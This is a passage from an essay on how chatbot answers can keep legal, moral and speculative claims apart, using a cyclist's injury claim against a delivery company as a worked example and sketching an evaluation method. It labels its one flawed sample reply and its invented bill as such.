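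The experiments are stronger evidence that values affect a debate's course than that an adjudicator reliably catches missing premises. Giovannelli and Kent present the debaters' records as a foundation for future tests of such arguments. Until those tests provide error rates for is-ought objections, developers should treat the second pass as a promising idea and have a person review what it flags.

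### Rewriting an answer about an employer

Suppose a cyclist writes to a chatbot: "A parcel company's driver ran a red light and knocked me off my bike in Leeds last month. The company makes its drivers deliver 180 parcels a day. Is it responsible?" The accident happened in November 2026, and the chatbot replies:

> Yes, the company is responsible. It put profit before safety by setting a target that no careful driver could meet, so it is liable for your injuries. The Delivery Targets Act bans quotas like this one. You will be compensated.

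The Delivery Targets Act is an invented bill, and for this example parliament has not passed it. The rest of the law is real.

Retrieval limited to English law in force in November 2026 would exclude the Act. It should also find the rule that employers are liable for harm their employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The Supreme Court restated the test for this liability in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023).

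Separate questions would break up the ambiguous "the company is responsible", and the legal question reveals a missing fact. Many delivery drivers are self-employed, and the rule usually doesn't cover them. The fields and labels would then look something like this, with an invented figure for the forecast:

| Claim | Kind | Place and date | Source or reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers are liable for employees' negligence at work | Legal | England, November 2026 | The Supreme Court's 2023 decision | High |
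| The driver was an employee | Factual, and important to the legal claim | Leeds, November 2026 | None yet | Unknown |
| The company should not have set this target | Moral | Not needed | Businesses shouldn't set targets that drivers can meet only by driving dangerously | No percentage |
| The company's insurer will offer to settle | Speculative | The coming months | It is hard to defend a driver who ran a red light | 80% if the driver was an employee |

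The second pass would flag "so it is liable", because the original reply supports this legal conclusion with the moral complaint that the company put profit before safety. The conclusion should rest on the rule about employees instead, and the complaint can stay as a separate moral claim with its principle stated. The second pass would also flag "You will be compensated", because nothing in the reply supports such certainty.

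After these changes, the answer might read:

> The company probably has to compensate you if the driver was an employee. English law at the time of your accident, in November 2026, required employers to compensate people whom their employees carelessly injured while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This usually doesn't cover self-employed drivers. Morally, I think the company is also at fault, because a business shouldn't set targets that drivers can meet only by driving dangerously, but the legal rule doesn't depend on that. A bill to ban such targets is before parliament, but it isn't law. If the driver was an employee and you can prove he ran the light, the company's insurer will probably offer to settle. Do you know who employed him?

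A critic could reasonably object that the new answer is about three times as long as the original, when the cyclist just wants to know whether she can get compensation. Hedging can make an answer hard to find, and for this reason OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, while ranking a confident wrong answer last. The rewrite reduces the problem by putting "Probably yes" first and tying the doubt to one fact that the cyclist can check. She didn't ask about the bill and it won't help her, so the sentence about it is worth including only if she is likely to have read about the bill and mistaken it for law.

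The rewrite still contains some judgement that the labels don't show. Suppose the driver was on a detour to pick up his own shopping when he hit her. To decide whether he was still acting in the course of his employment, a court would ask whether the driving was so closely connected with his authorized work that it could fairly count as part of the job. A model can describe that test as law, but it should present its own conclusion about the detour as an estimate of how a court would judge it.

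Some developers would prefer to remove the moral sentence. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim of helping people make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda, and repeating the same moral opinion to millions of users could steer many of them. But leaving the opinion out also influences readers. A cyclist who reads only that employers pay even if they did nothing wrong might conclude that the company did nothing wrong. Giovannelli and Kent make a similar point about CHAL, where setting the ethics weight to zero does not remove the values a model learned in training.

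A model could instead describe two moral views and let the cyclist choose, but it would still have to decide which two to describe. When a question can reasonably be read as moral, giving a short opinion and stating the principle behind it seems better than saying nothing, because the reader can reject the principle. When someone asks only about a filing deadline, the model has no reason to add a moral opinion.

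### A test of all three kinds of claim

Researchers could compare these methods by asking a model one ordinary question, "Is the company responsible?", and scoring every legal, moral and speculative claim in the answer. They would write several versions of each case, changing one thing at a time. They would also include the relevant law in the prompt, so that they don't mistake a model's ignorance of the law for a failure to separate the claims.

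In a version of the cyclist's case, the accident happened two and a half years ago, the driver was an employee, and the supplied law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence regardless of how the employer behaved. The table shows how three changes should affect the answer.

| Change to the case | Legal claim | Moral claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time limit for suing is two years instead of three | Should change | Should stay the same | Should change |
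| Managers knew that drivers were running red lights and joked about it | Should stay the same | Should become harsher | May change |
| The company's insurer stops settling claims like this | Should stay the same | Should stay the same | Should change |

Researchers would count how often a claim changed when it should have stayed the same. They would also give each model the same case twice, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model's legal claim changes in 12% of 400 pairs when the managers' jokes are added, and in 5% of 400 pairs when the case is repeated. The difference of 7 percentage points estimates how often the company's bad behaviour affects the legal claim. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points.

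A model could avoid these errors by saying very little, so the test should also record how often an answer includes each kind of claim the question requires. It should report each kind of error separately, since an average could hide the fact that a model forecasts well but regularly presents moral opinions as law.

Each kind of claim needs a different kind of grading. Lawyers can check whether a legal claim follows from the supplied law. Forecasts need to be about real cases that are still pending, so that researchers can score them with the Brier score once the courts have ruled. Moral claims have no agreed answer key, so graders would check whether the model states a principle, applies it to the right facts and reaches the same verdict about a similar company in another case, not whether they agree with the verdict.

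At least two people should label a sample of the claims independently, and the researchers should allow for agreement by luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two reviewers agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. A low κ for claims about reasonable care would show that even trained people can't label them consistently, and the test should then accept more than one label for those claims.

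Finally, ordinary readers would see the answers without the researchers' labels and say what they think the law requires, whether the company behaved wrongly, what will probably happen and what they would do next. Comparing answers to the same cases from a plain prompt, separate questions, fixed fields, labels and a second pass would show which method leaves the fewest readers with a false belief about the law, and whether the extra detail makes readers more likely to miss the answer they needed.
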